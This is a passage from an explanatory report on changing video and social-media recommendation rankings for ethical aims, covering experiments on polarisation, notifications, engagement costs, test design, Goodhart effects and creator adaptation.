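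Long-term training is also hard to test before launch. Past data cannot show whether viewers would have returned under a ranking they never saw, so *SaFRO* used a simulator to predict who would come back the next day. An error in the simulator can make a bad ranking look good. Pinterest's engineers relied on a faster substitute, sessions with meaningful activity, and tested their system on 1.5% of home-feed traffic for three to four weeks. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that these sessions correlated with weekly use, with a p-value below 0.01. With so much data, even a weak correlation would produce a p-value that low, so it does not establish that the substitute is good.

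The method is most convincing where the later benefit is easy to observe. Stray and colleagues cite an educational recommender that planned a sequence of material for each student. Its users learned faster and completed more courses than students who followed a fixed sequence. A video platform could try the same approach for viewers who say they want to learn a language, using later test results as the reward. The platform has no comparable measure for general viewing, and a satisfaction term with a published weight would be easier to check and reverse than this method.

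## What the changes cost in engagement

An ethical gain has to reduce engagement only if the ranking already lies on its trade-off curve. Finding out whether a real platform's ranking does takes experiments, and the answer can depend on how long they last and which measure of engagement they use. When YouTube switched to watch time in 2012, for example, views fell while viewing time rose.

| Result for engagement | Mechanism | Example |
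|---|---|---|
| The change pays for itself | The old system used up attention on things that brought few extra visits, or lacked information about what people wanted | Sending fewer notifications |
| The change costs now and repays later | Bad content attracts clicks at once but drives people away slowly | Demoting clickbait |
| The change simply costs | People use the platform more under the old system and continue to do so | Showing the newest posts first |

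### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. They did not need the platforms' cooperation because they used a browser extension, which 9,386 American participants installed and kept for at least a week. The extension intercepted the first few dozen posts in each feed and sent them to the researchers' server, which changed the selection or the order. The server returned the control group's posts unchanged, so both groups experienced the same delay.

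Two of the rankings only reordered posts. Both promoted "bridging" posts, which showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one also demoted posts with insults, fearmongering or moral outrage. Two more rankings replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans and the other with posts that a language model predicted supporters of both parties would value. The fifth added news from 95 reliable outlets, which made up at most 15% of the feed.

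The researchers mainly wanted to reduce affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and towards the other. Across the five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap averaged about 40 points on a warmth scale from 0 to 100, and it narrowed by 1.5 points. The researchers equate this with reversing two and a half years of the average rise in the United States.

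The researchers tested ten main outcomes, so one modest effect could be due to chance. Two earlier experiments make that less likely. Piccardi and colleagues found a reduction of 2.1 points on X, and Levy found one of about 1 point after asking people to subscribe to news from the other political side.

Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The paper calls the effects on engagement "small and sometimes positive", but participants averaged only 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 1.8 on Reddit and 3.0 on X in the browser where the extension ran. Their time therefore fell by about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and rose by about 11% on X. A platform would probably not consider a 7% loss small, since YouTube launched a new ranking system for a gain of 0.21%.

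These three figures probably describe only the two bridging rankings, although the paper presents them as the average for all five rankings. They are almost identical to the paper's separate results for the bridging rankings, whereas a simple average of all five would be −0.29 minutes for Facebook, −0.12 for Reddit and +0.13 for X. The results for each ranking are more informative. In the table, bold marks effects that would have less than a 5% chance of arising if the ranking made no difference.

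| Ranking | Polarisation (standard deviations) | Reported experiences (standard deviations) | Facebook (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote bridging posts | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Promote bridging posts, demote toxic ones | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **−0.22** | **+0.48** |
| Challenge stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | −0.14 | **+0.36** |
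| Favour posts both parties would value | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | **−0.51** |
| Add news | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | −0.04 | +0.19 |

On X, a ranking that demoted toxic posts and promoted bridging ones raised time spent by 16%, while one that favoured posts both parties would value cut it by 17%. The effect on engagement therefore depends on the new ranking's design as well as on the platform.

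The increase in time spent on X suggests that its own ranking was not producing as much use as it could. Likes, replies and other actions also rose under the ranking that demoted toxic posts, so people were probably not just spending longer looking for something worth reading. The extra time came from regular users, since the increase disappeared when the researchers excluded everyone who had used X for more than five minutes a week beforehand.

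The changes also worsened users' reported experiences, by 0.04 standard deviations overall on an index that covered matters such as meaningful connections and learning something useful. Most of the decline came from the rankings that challenged stereotypes or added news. Stray, Baker and colleagues suggest that negative news may have upset people, or that posts from accounts they did not follow may have displaced ones they valued. However, the ranking that favoured posts both parties would value also added posts from accounts users did not follow, without a detectable decline in reported experiences.

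The experiment detected no effect on well-being. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.04 to +0.03 standard deviations, which rules out large effects but not small ones. The experiment also detected no effect on knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party or support for political violence.

### What a desktop experiment can show about video

The Challenge shows that an outside team can reorder a large platform's feed and increase the time people spend on it. Video companies tune their rankings in similar ways, so some of them may also be able to improve their rankings without losing engagement. The experiment cannot show which companies could do this, and its effect sizes would not apply to a video app.

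The extension worked only in Chrome on desktop computers, so someone who spent less time on Facebook on a computer may have spent more on a phone, where most social media use takes place. The classifiers read text, and the researchers left photos and videos without captions in their original positions in the feed. A video platform would have to judge compassion or outrage from speech, pictures and tone, and would probably make different mistakes.

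A poor recommendation also interrupts people more in a short-video app, which fills the screen with one video and starts playing it, than in a feed of posts, where a reader can pass over a dull one almost without noticing. An ethical ranking could therefore lose more engagement in a short-video app if it picks less appealing videos, or gain more if it removes videos that annoy people.

Finally, the researchers changed what participants saw but not what other people posted. If a platform adopted the new ranking for everyone, creators would have a reason to make more of what it favoured. Stray, Baker and colleagues expect this to reduce polarisation further. It could also reduce the loss of engagement if creators learned to make bridging videos that people enjoyed, but the experiment did not test this.

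### Changes that pay for themselves

The mechanism is easiest to see with notifications. An ordinary system sends them to the people most likely to tap on them, but many of those people would have opened the app anyway. A better system uses the incremental effect:

incremental effect = P(visit | notification) − P(visit | no notification)

Suppose people in one group visit on 90% of days with a notification and 88% without one, while people in another group visit on 40% and 20%. A model that predicts taps would favour the first group, even though 100 notifications bring only two extra visits there, compared with 20 in the second group. Moving ten notifications from the first group to the second would gain almost two visits, so the platform could send far fewer in total without losing any visits.

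Meta (2022) says that Instagram's new notification model sent substantially fewer notifications than the previous one, with no decline in engagement. Facebook has also filtered out less relevant notifications, according to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a paper on industry experience with long experiments.

Twitter tested a system that accounted for how each notification would affect a person's later behaviour. *Should I send this notification?* (2022) reports that it sent significantly fewer notifications and that people opened a much higher share of them. The open rate alone is weak evidence, because a system can raise it by sending notifications only to the users most likely to open them. The share of users who could still receive notifications rose slightly, but this could have been due to chance.

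Better information about what interests viewers can also raise engagement. Meta's survey model for Facebook Reels increased both engagement and ratings because it helped the system distinguish videos people found interesting from ones that had only kept them watching.

A team should not expect to repeat these gains indefinitely. Once a platform has stopped sending useless notifications, any further cut will remove some that bring people back. The same limit applies to other changes that make up for the engagement they lose, because they do so by fixing inefficiencies in the old system.

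### Changes that cost now and repay later

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) combines public evidence with the experience of people from seven large platforms. In one experiment it describes, Facebook removed some of the quality terms from its scoring formula for a random group of users. The most important terms demoted clickbait and "ad farms", pages that exist mainly to carry advertisements.

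After a month, users whose ranking left out the quality terms were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts than people on the normal ranking, so the terms appeared to reduce engagement. After two years, however, these users were less active than everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues take the two-year result from a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz and do not give its size.

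Watch time followed a similar course when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos. It was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months.

Removing misleading titles reduces clicks immediately, but visits increase only gradually, because each title that disappoints a viewer makes their next visit just slightly less likely. *Evaluating for the long term* reports that when a social media company changes its ranking, the effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size.

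A simple model combines the two effects:

effect after t days = −a + b × (1 − 2^(−t/30))

Here a is the immediate loss and b is the gain that builds up. Suppose a is 0.5% and b is 1%.

| Time since the change | Effect on engagement |
|---|---|
| 1 week | −0.35% |
| 2 weeks | −0.22% |
| 30 days | 0 |
| 90 days | +0.38% |
| Eventually | +0.50% |

Experiments that decide whether to launch a change typically last one or two weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues. In this example, a company that stopped at two weeks would reject a change that would have increased engagement. But an early recovery does not prove that the effect will eventually become positive. If b were only 0.3%, the effect would improve every month and still never rise above −0.2%.

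The delayed gain also depends on bad videos driving viewers away, so removing habit-forming videos that people regret may bring no later reward.

### Changes that simply cost

The best-documented losses come from showing posts in chronological order instead of ranking them by predicted engagement. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook test of a partly chronological feed in which time spent fell by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. In a larger experiment in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. On Twitter, people in a long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

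People at the workshop reported that such losses lasted for months or years. The losses occur because a chronological feed ignores what the platform knows about each person's interests. People have to scroll past more posts that do not interest them, and many stop sooner.

The ethical gain from this change is also doubtful. In the 2020 experiment, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, because the normal rankings had included quality terms as well as engagement. A team that wants to reduce the influence of engagement should therefore keep the quality terms.

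Facebook found a cost that was harder to avoid when it demoted posts that users were likely to consider "bad for the world". *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes the tests, drawing on an internal summary. When asked whether posts were good or bad for the world, users were more likely to answer "bad" for posts that reached many people. Engineers trained a model to predict these answers and demoted the posts that scored worst. People then saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often.

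The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce visits or time spent, and Facebook approved the change. A spokesman told the reporters that the company never changed the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

These results fit a curve in which engagement stays flat at first, then falls steeply as demotion gets stronger. Mild demotion removed some bad posts without measurably reducing engagement, while stronger demotion also removed posts that brought people back. This happened because, as Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018, people engage more with content as it approaches the limit of what the rules allow, even when they say afterwards that they do not like it.

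The stronger version reduced visits at first, but later gains might have made up for the loss if Facebook had left it running, as happened with the clickbait terms. The published account covers only early tests, so it doesn't show whether the drop would have been permanent.

### When people click less on what they value more

A platform may lose engagement even though its users think the new recommendations are better. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) measured both effects in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read various news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to, then trained a separate model on each type of answer. In the main experiment, 6,488 new people responded to 42 posts. Most then received one article chosen by one of the models, while a control group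 received a random one.

The main comparison covered the 2,504 people for whom the two models would have chosen different articles.

| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (1 to 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it (1 to 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt that the time was well spent (1 to 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (1 to 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
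| Amount they would pay per month | 1.84 | 2.19 |

Following people's ideals cut clicks by 23% but raised the amount they said they would pay by 19%. As a rough illustration, suppose advertising income changes in proportion to clicks, and subscription income in proportion to the amount people say they would pay. A company would then break even on the change if subscriptions supplied about 55% of its income, and would lose money if it relied entirely on advertising.

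This calculation probably overstates both effects. Nobody had to pay, and people often name higher prices than they would actually pay. The fall in clicks applies only where the two models' recommendations differ, so it would be smaller across a whole feed. Everyone had to read an article, so the experiment could not show whether people would have closed the app or come back the next day. The experiment is good evidence that people distinguish enjoyment from benefit, but weak evidence about long-run engagement on a video platform.

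Later studies examined lists and feeds instead of single articles, but they do not show that a platform could follow people's ideals without losing clicks. The CTRL-Rec study of film requests was too small to rule out a moderate loss, and Meta's survey asked about people's interests, which are closer to their actual preferences than to their ideal ones.

Another early study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), asked people about the posts that an engagement ranking had chosen. In February 2023, the researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users. One set held the first ten tweets from Twitter's ranking, and the other held the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. The users then rated the tweets in a random order.

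Users rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones. If ratings followed a normal distribution, a random ranked tweet would be rated higher than a random chronological one about 52% of the time. For political tweets, users rated the ranked ones 0.18 standard deviations lower. People used Twitter's chronological feed much less, so the ranking was much better at increasing use than at finding tweets that people said they wanted.

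The tweets that Twitter's ranking selected also expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility between political parties (0.24 standard deviations overall), whether towards the reader's opponents or allies. Milli, Carroll and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person had rated highest. It contained less anger and hostility, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other party. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Choosing the less hostile tweet when two were rated equally reduced this problem.

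The third feed existed only as a calculation, so the audit could not measure how much engagement it would have lost. Later experiments changed what people actually saw. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) switched X users between the ranked and chronological feeds and found mixed effects on engagement but no change in affective polarisation. Northwestern University (2026) reported that in a two-month experiment on Bluesky, a smaller social network, more varied feeds reduced exposure to toxic posts while people enjoyed the platform as much as before. Bluesky's users lean to the left, and the effects on individual engagement were modest. Together with the gains on X in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, these results suggest that reducing hostility in a feed need not greatly reduce engagement, at least on text-based platforms.

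### Why published results look better than average

Companies tend to publish the changes they kept, and they tend to keep changes that did not reduce engagement. Facebook, for example, tested demoting posts that were "bad for the world". A stronger version reduced visits, and the company approved a weaker one that did not. If it had published only the approved version, readers would not have known about the drop in visits.

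A calculation shows how misleading this selection could be. Suppose a company tests 100 ethical changes that reduce engagement by 0.3% on average. The true effects have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and each measurement has a typical error of 0.1 points. If the company publishes only the changes that appear not to reduce engagement, it will publish about 17. These will show an average gain of 0.17%, even though the 100 changes reduced engagement on average. The true average gain for the 17 is about 0.12%, and the rest is luck in measurement.

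If the experiment was sound, a published success shows that at least one change of that kind improved matters on that platform without reducing engagement. A team planning its first redesign also needs to know how often such changes succeed, which a published success cannot show.

Companies can also overestimate the conflict between quality and engagement. Suppose a platform shows a post if the sum of its quality and predicted engagement is high enough. Any post shown despite low predicted engagement must then have high quality, so the two will appear to conflict in the feed even if they are unrelated among all posts. Cunningham and colleagues warn against judging the relationship from posts that a ranking has already selected. A random sample of candidate posts would give a less biased estimate.

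Companies have much less control over which results are published from independent experiments. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge and Khambatta and colleagues' study both registered their main outcomes in advance, which made it harder to report only the favourable ones. Leaked documents reveal tests that companies chose not to publish, but leakers may select the most damaging ones.

Good results can also go unpublished. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their models of survey answers was correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. The Knight-Georgetown Institute has proposed that platforms run holdout experiments for at least 12 months and publish the combined results. Publishing every result, including failures, would show how often ethical changes reduce engagement.

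### Why one company may be unable to move alone

A company that accepts a loss of engagement may also lose viewers to its rivals. Suppose people spend 60 minutes a day on each of two video apps, and that if either app removes features that keep people watching longer than they want, its users spend 15 fewer minutes a day there and 10 more on the other app.

| | App B keeps the features | App B removes them |
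|---|---|---|
| App A keeps the features | A: 60, B: 60 | A: 70, B: 45 |
| App A removes them | A: 45, B: 70 | A: 55, B: 55 |

Whatever B does, A gets 15 more minutes of viewing by keeping the features, and the same is true for B. If both remove them, each loses five minutes, and every viewer watches ten fewer minutes a day. Under an agreement or rule that covered both companies, each would therefore lose a third as much viewing time as it would by acting alone. These numbers are invented, and the real loss depends on how readily people switch apps.

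People can also choose to keep using a platform that they wish did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) call this a product market trap in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They ran experiments with real incentives on more than 1,000 American college students to measure how much the students valued TikTok and Instagram. The researchers' summary, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), gives the average results for TikTok.

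| Situation | Average value for four weeks |
|---|---|
| Keeping one's own access while others use TikTok | Users would pay $55 |
| Keeping one's own access when fewer people on campus use it | Users would pay $39 |
| Turning TikTok off for everyone on campus, including oneself | Users would pay $24 |
| The same, counting students who do not use TikTok | Students would pay $43 |

The first and third rows are consistent because they compare different situations. If a student values a campus where nobody has TikTok at $0, they value one where everyone has it at −$24. They value being the only one without it at −$79, which is $55 lower still. Each student therefore prefers to use TikTok as long as others do, although on average these users would prefer that nobody on campus had it. When asked why they used a product they wished everyone would lose, students most often mentioned the fear of missing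 out.

An engagement metric records only the choice between −$24 and −$79, and counts it as a success. A platform can even increase engagement by making life worse for people who stay away, such as by making it harder to see a friend's video without an account. If it removed that barrier, engagement would fall, but people had felt forced into some of the lost viewing.

Bursztyn and colleagues studied students' choices about whole platforms, so their results do not show how much a company would lose by changing only its ranking. They do suggest why a better ranking may not draw viewers from a rival. A student who would be happier on a calmer app still has a reason to stay where her friends are, and better videos on the calmer app would not remove that reason. The problem is probably smaller on services where people mostly watch alone, such as a site for long documentaries, than on those where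 people watch to keep up with their friends.

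## Testing the new system and spotting failure

Adding an ethical aim to the ranking does not guarantee that anyone benefits. Viewers and creators may respond in unexpected ways, and the recommender keeps learning from their responses. Some effects take months to appear.

### The test plan

A team should write its test plan before it sees any results. Otherwise, with dozens of measures to choose from, it could almost always find one that had improved. The plan below uses the aim from the earlier example, that the platform should not keep people longer than they want to stay.

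| Step | What to settle in advance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the measures | One primary measure and a limit for each guardrail metric | The gap between wanted and actual viewing time falls by a fifth; the share of worthwhile visits falls by no more than 1% |
| 2. Run the A/B test | Its length, its size and checks on the assignment | Four weeks, after a trial run with the old ranking in both groups |
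| 3. Keep a holdout group | Its size and end date | 1% of users stay on the old ranking for 12 months |
| 4. Survey people outside the app | The sample, questions and payment | Paid email surveys at the start and after six months |
| 5. Break the results down | The groups, defined by behaviour before the test | The heaviest 5% of users, under-18s, new users, speakers of smaller languages |
| 6. Set the stopping rule | The results that would end the launch, and who decides | A guardrail metric fails, either overall or among under-18s |

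*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) sorts metrics by their role in the decision. Success metrics should improve. A deterioration metric blocks a launch if it shows clear evidence of harm, while a guardrail metric blocks it unless the data rule out harm beyond a set limit. Quality metrics check the experiment itself, for example by comparing the sizes of the two groups with the planned split.

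Suppose the test estimates that the share of worthwhile visits fell by 0.3%, and the limit is a 1% fall. If the confidence interval runs from −0.8% to +0.2%, the guardrail metric passes. If it runs from −1.4% to +0.8%, the metric fails, even though the fall is not statistically significant. Small groups, such as minors, tend to produce wide intervals, so a team that treated "no significant harm" as a pass would protect these groups least.

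The number of metrics also affects the chance of a wrong decision. If a team tests five independent success metrics at the 5% level and launches when any one of them improves, a useless change has a 23% chance of passing. Testing each at the 1% level lowers that chance to about 5%. Guardrail metrics need no such correction, because all of them have to pass. However, each extra one makes the team more likely to reject a good change. With five independent guardrail metrics, each with an 80% chance of passing a harmless change, only 33% of harmless changes would pass them all. The team needs either a larger test or fewer guardrail metrics.

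The A/B test should run for its planned length unless a result crosses a safety limit. An early fall in clicks should not end the test, since demoting clickbait can reduce engagement at first and raise it later. The holdout group then shows whether the effects last.

A survey outside the app can reach people who have stopped opening it, whom an in-app survey would miss. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes POPROX, a news recommender built for research, which surveys its readers separately. The surveys cover "passive" readers, whose behaviour reveals little about their satisfaction, and collect the personal characteristics needed to compare groups. The team kept the surveys short by asking only one question per topic, but very few people answered the weekly ones. A well-being test needs thousands of answers, as calculated earlier, so a platform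 running one should expect to pay for them.

### The sleep-reminder experiment

In 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to reduce late-night use. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports that the campaign increased late-night use instead.

The platform asked 28 celebrities to record short videos in which they told viewers, in a friendly way, that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May, it promoted these videos to a randomly chosen 10% of users. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it ranked the reminders for these users by

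score = ordinary score + b

where b is a fixed bonus whose size the platform did not disclose. Once a reminder had appeared in someone's feed, that person's bonus ended. The campaign therefore directly changed at most one recommendation per person, on a platform where a typical user receives about 400 a day.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 control users. About 18% of the treated users and 2% of the control users received a reminder. The table shows how much more the treated group used the app.

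| | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +14.75% | +2.18% |
| One week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| Four weeks later | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| Eight weeks later | +3.6% | No detectable effect |

These averages include the many treated users who never received a reminder. Among people who received one because of the campaign, late-night use rose by an estimated 93%. This effect is remarkably large for one short video, so the result needs replication. The evidence for a lasting rise is strong for late-night use but weaker for total use, where the rise was not significant at the usual 5% level in several of the later weeks.

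Luo and colleagues attribute the rise to the recommender's learning. They argue that it had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos. Because it rarely showed them any, it collected little evidence to correct the mistake. The reminders supplied that evidence, and the recommender used people's responses to choose more appealing videos after the campaign ended. They tested this account against several alternatives.

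| Alternative explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The two groups differed for some other reason | Use also differs among people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. | Their use did not differ |
| The reminders were a novelty | The effect ends soon after the campaign | Late-night use stayed higher for eight weeks |
| People became more attached to the platform | They also watch more live streams, which this ranking does not control | Live-stream viewing did not change |
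| The reminders advertised celebrity videos | People become more willing to watch celebrity and related videos in particular | People watched a larger share of the videos they received in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrity content |

The recommender also chose a different mix of videos. In the campaign week, the share of gaming videos in treated users' feeds rose by 3.9% and that of celebrity entertainment by 1.5%, while the share of videos about books fell by 2.4%. Across 38 categories, the share tended to rise most for subjects that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign. Most of these shifts persisted over the following eight weeks.

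This is good evidence that the feeds changed, but the researchers inferred the retraining from those changes and did not observe it. The shifts were also small. A 1.5% rise takes celebrity videos from 2.03% of the feed to about 2.06%, so a better choice of individual videos within each category would have to explain much of the extra viewing. A few late nights may also have changed people's sleeping habits, and because the comparison of feeds covers whole days, some of the shift could reflect what people watch at night.

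The researchers also expected the largest changes among people who had previously received a moderate number of celebrity videos. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. A more direct test would be to run the same campaign in two groups and keep one group's responses to the reminders out of the training data. If late-night use rose equally in both, retraining on those responses could not be the cause.

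The experiment did not measure sleep or well-being, so it cannot show how much the extra viewing harmed anyone. The reminders may have worked for a few people. Among participants who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2% lower in the treated group, although this difference could easily be due to chance.

Whether this campaign looked successful would have depended on the team's primary measure. Counting how many people saw a reminder would have shown an eightfold increase, while measuring late-night use would have revealed within a week that the campaign was failing. Pop-up reminders, like those discussed earlier, would not add videos to the feed, but the team would still have to check what the recommender learned from people's behaviour afterwards.

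### When the measure rises and the aim does not

A satisfaction model learns from past survey answers, so its predictions can become less accurate as viewers' tastes and the available videos change. A growing gap between its predictions and new answers is the sign of this drift. If the model predicts that 70% of viewers will be satisfied, measuring the true share to within one percentage point takes about 8,000 answers. On Kuaishou, where Li and colleagues received fewer than one answer per 10,000 views, that would require more than 80 million views. A huge platform can collect this many answers quickly, but a language group with a million views a day would need almost three months.

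Predictions can also fail because the ranking relies on them. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. This happens in recommendation partly because ranking by a prediction pushes the videos that the model overrates toward the top.

Suppose a model scores 1,000 candidate videos by their chance of satisfying the viewer. Its scores for 990 of them are correct and spread evenly between 0 and 0.90. It gives the other ten a score of 0.95, but their true chance is 0.30.

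| Videos selected | Average predicted satisfaction | Average true satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Top 500 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Top 100 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Top 20 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Top 10 | 0.95 | 0.30 |

Selecting videos more strictly by their predicted score improves results at first and then worsens them, even as the predicted score keeps rising. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a similar theoretical result. Stronger optimisation remains useful when extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors in the measure. As extreme errors become relatively more common, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. A model that is accurate on average can therefore still be poor at choosing the top video.

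To distinguish drift from this kind of failure, a team can survey viewers about the top-ranked videos and a random sample of the candidates. Drift usually affects the predictions for both sets. If the predictions are accurate for the random sample but much too high for the top-ranked videos, the ranking is selecting videos that the model overestimates. A small overestimate for the top-ranked videos is normal.

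*Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on AI models for legal reasoning, offers two warning measures that a platform could borrow. One is the correlation between the proxy and the true measure over a recent period, which falls towards zero as they separate. The other compares how far each has risen:

gap = rise in proxy − α × rise in true measure

The constant α comes from an early period in which predicted satisfaction and survey scores are assumed to move together. If predicted satisfaction rose two points for every one-point rise in the survey during that period, α is 2. If predicted satisfaction has since risen by five points in total and the survey by one, the gap is 5 − (2 × 1) = 3. A team should track both the gap and the correlation, because the correlation can stay high while the model overestimates every video by a growing amount.

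Even newly collected survey answers may not reflect whether the system is achieving its aim. People could rate each video more highly and still stay up later than they wanted, so the primary measure should not be the quantity that the ranking maximises.

### When creators adapt to the new score

Creators can also make a measure less reliable by changing their videos. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can increase engagement by improving quality, which benefits viewers, or by using tricks such as clickbait, which harm them. When the platform ranks by watch time, the tricks correspond to the "moreishness" that Kleinberg and colleagues described.

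In a simple version, a video has quality x and a level of tricks y:

engagement = x + y

viewer's benefit = 1 + x − y

creator's cost = x + γy

Here γ is the cost of tricks relative to quality. Two creators each make one video, and the one that the platform recommends earns 1. A viewer refuses any video that would bring a negative benefit. Solving the model gives these averages for the recommended video:

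| The platform ranks by | Cost of tricks (γ) | Quality | Viewer's benefit | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 2.33 |
| Engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 1.19 |
| Quality | 0 or 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 0 or 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Viewers are worse off when the platform ranks videos by engagement than when it recommends them at random. Creators make no effort when recommendations are random, but they also have no reason to use tricks. Under engagement ranking, better videos also contain more tricks, because viewers tolerate more tricks in a better video.

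Making tricks harder lowers quality because creators put more of their effort into them. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that publishing the scoring formula might improve quality, because creators would no longer have to work out how to game it. In this example, however, making tricks effortless also reduces the viewer's benefit from 0.08 to zero, so higher quality alone would be a misleading sign of success.

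Ranking by engagement produces the most engagement here because all viewers are alike. Immorlica and colleagues prove that ranking by quality can produce more engagement when viewers differ enough in their tolerance for tricks. With such viewers, ranking by engagement leads each creator to target one kind of viewer, which leaves less reason to invest in quality.

A test of the link between quality and tricks used survey data from 1,730 Twitter users, with likes as a sign of quality and anger as a sign of tricks. Angrier tweets had more likes, but the correlation was only 0.13 in the ranked feed. This is weak support for the model, since anger may itself attract likes. The model also assumes that viewers can judge a video before watching it, which a misleading title is designed to prevent.

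No platform can observe quality directly, so Immorlica and colleagues suggest collecting occasional user feedback as a noisy substitute. Creators could learn to game this too, for instance by asking viewers for five stars. Creators may also act on their beliefs about the ranking even if those beliefs are wrong. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) cites research in which creators who thought algorithms favoured provocative content changed their own content accordingly.

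The problem gets worse when videos are cheap to produce. *After One-Click Video* models producers who design a video's cover and first three seconds to pass the platform's trial. In this model, if the supply of new videos triples and all the added ones are made to just pass the trial, good videos make up about 7% of the most widely promoted group.

A holdout group cannot show whether creators are adapting their videos to the score, because its members see the same creators' videos as everyone else. The team should instead track features that are easy to add, such as exaggerated thumbnails or requests for ratings. If these become more common but viewers' next-day ratings do not improve, creators are probably adapting to the score. Launching in some countries before others would also allow a comparison, at least for creators who work mainly for a local audience.

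### When the test groups affect each other

An A/B test relies on the new ranking not affecting the control group, but both rankings usually learn from the same data. If viewers who get the new ranking watch more new videos, the old ranking will learn from the shared data which of those videos are good and start recommending them too. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call this symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*.

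An experiment that assigned whole countries to a ranking that promoted recently published content showed signs that the treatment also affected the control countries. People in the control countries watched more of this content if their tastes overlapped with those in the treated countries. The correlation could have another cause, but there was almost no such pattern among the treated countries, as we would expect if the treatment had spilled over.

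The bias can even make the worse system score higher. Suppose ranking A always shows proven favourites, while ranking B tries unfamiliar videos and sometimes disappoints people. In a test where they share data, A learns from B's discoveries without disappointing its own viewers, so it may look better even if its recommendations would soon become stale without B. Li, Wang and Wang (2025) prove in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* that this reversal can happen with simple learning algorithms. A ranking that gives new creators a fair trial also has to try unfamiliar videos, so an ordinary test may undervalue it.

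They also propose checking whether overall results improve as the team moves more users to the apparent winner. If results get worse, the winner was probably relying on the other system's discoveries.

There are three main ways to separate the groups, and each has a drawback.

| Method | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Assign whole countries or clusters of similar users | Results are less precise, and some influence still crosses between clusters |
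| Train each ranking only on its own group's data | Both have less data, which may harm one more than the other |
| Divide creators as well as viewers, and show each group only its own creators | Viewers have fewer good videos to choose from |

Assigning users in clusters rather than individually can make the results much less precise. With a million users in 10,000 equal clusters, the typical error is ten times as large, according to Brennan and colleagues' approximation.

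Dividing creators among test groups can distort the results even when every group has the same ranking. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind at Snap. In a group with 10% of viewers, cutting the share of creators available to them from 70% to 10% reduced the time they spent on new, unfamiliar content by 12.3%. In a group with only 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, that time fell by 29.8%. The effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large, but tests of fairness to new creators depend on new, unfamiliar content.

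A larger platform may not solve the problem. In their model, if outstanding matches between viewers and videos are common enough, the loss from keeping a share p of creators is about

loss = 1 − p^(1/α)

where a higher α means that outstanding matches are rarer. With α = 10, keeping 10% of creators loses 21% of the value of the best match, however many creators the platform has. Shen and colleagues recommend estimating this loss before the test and using a different design if it is too large.

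### When the average hides a harmed minority

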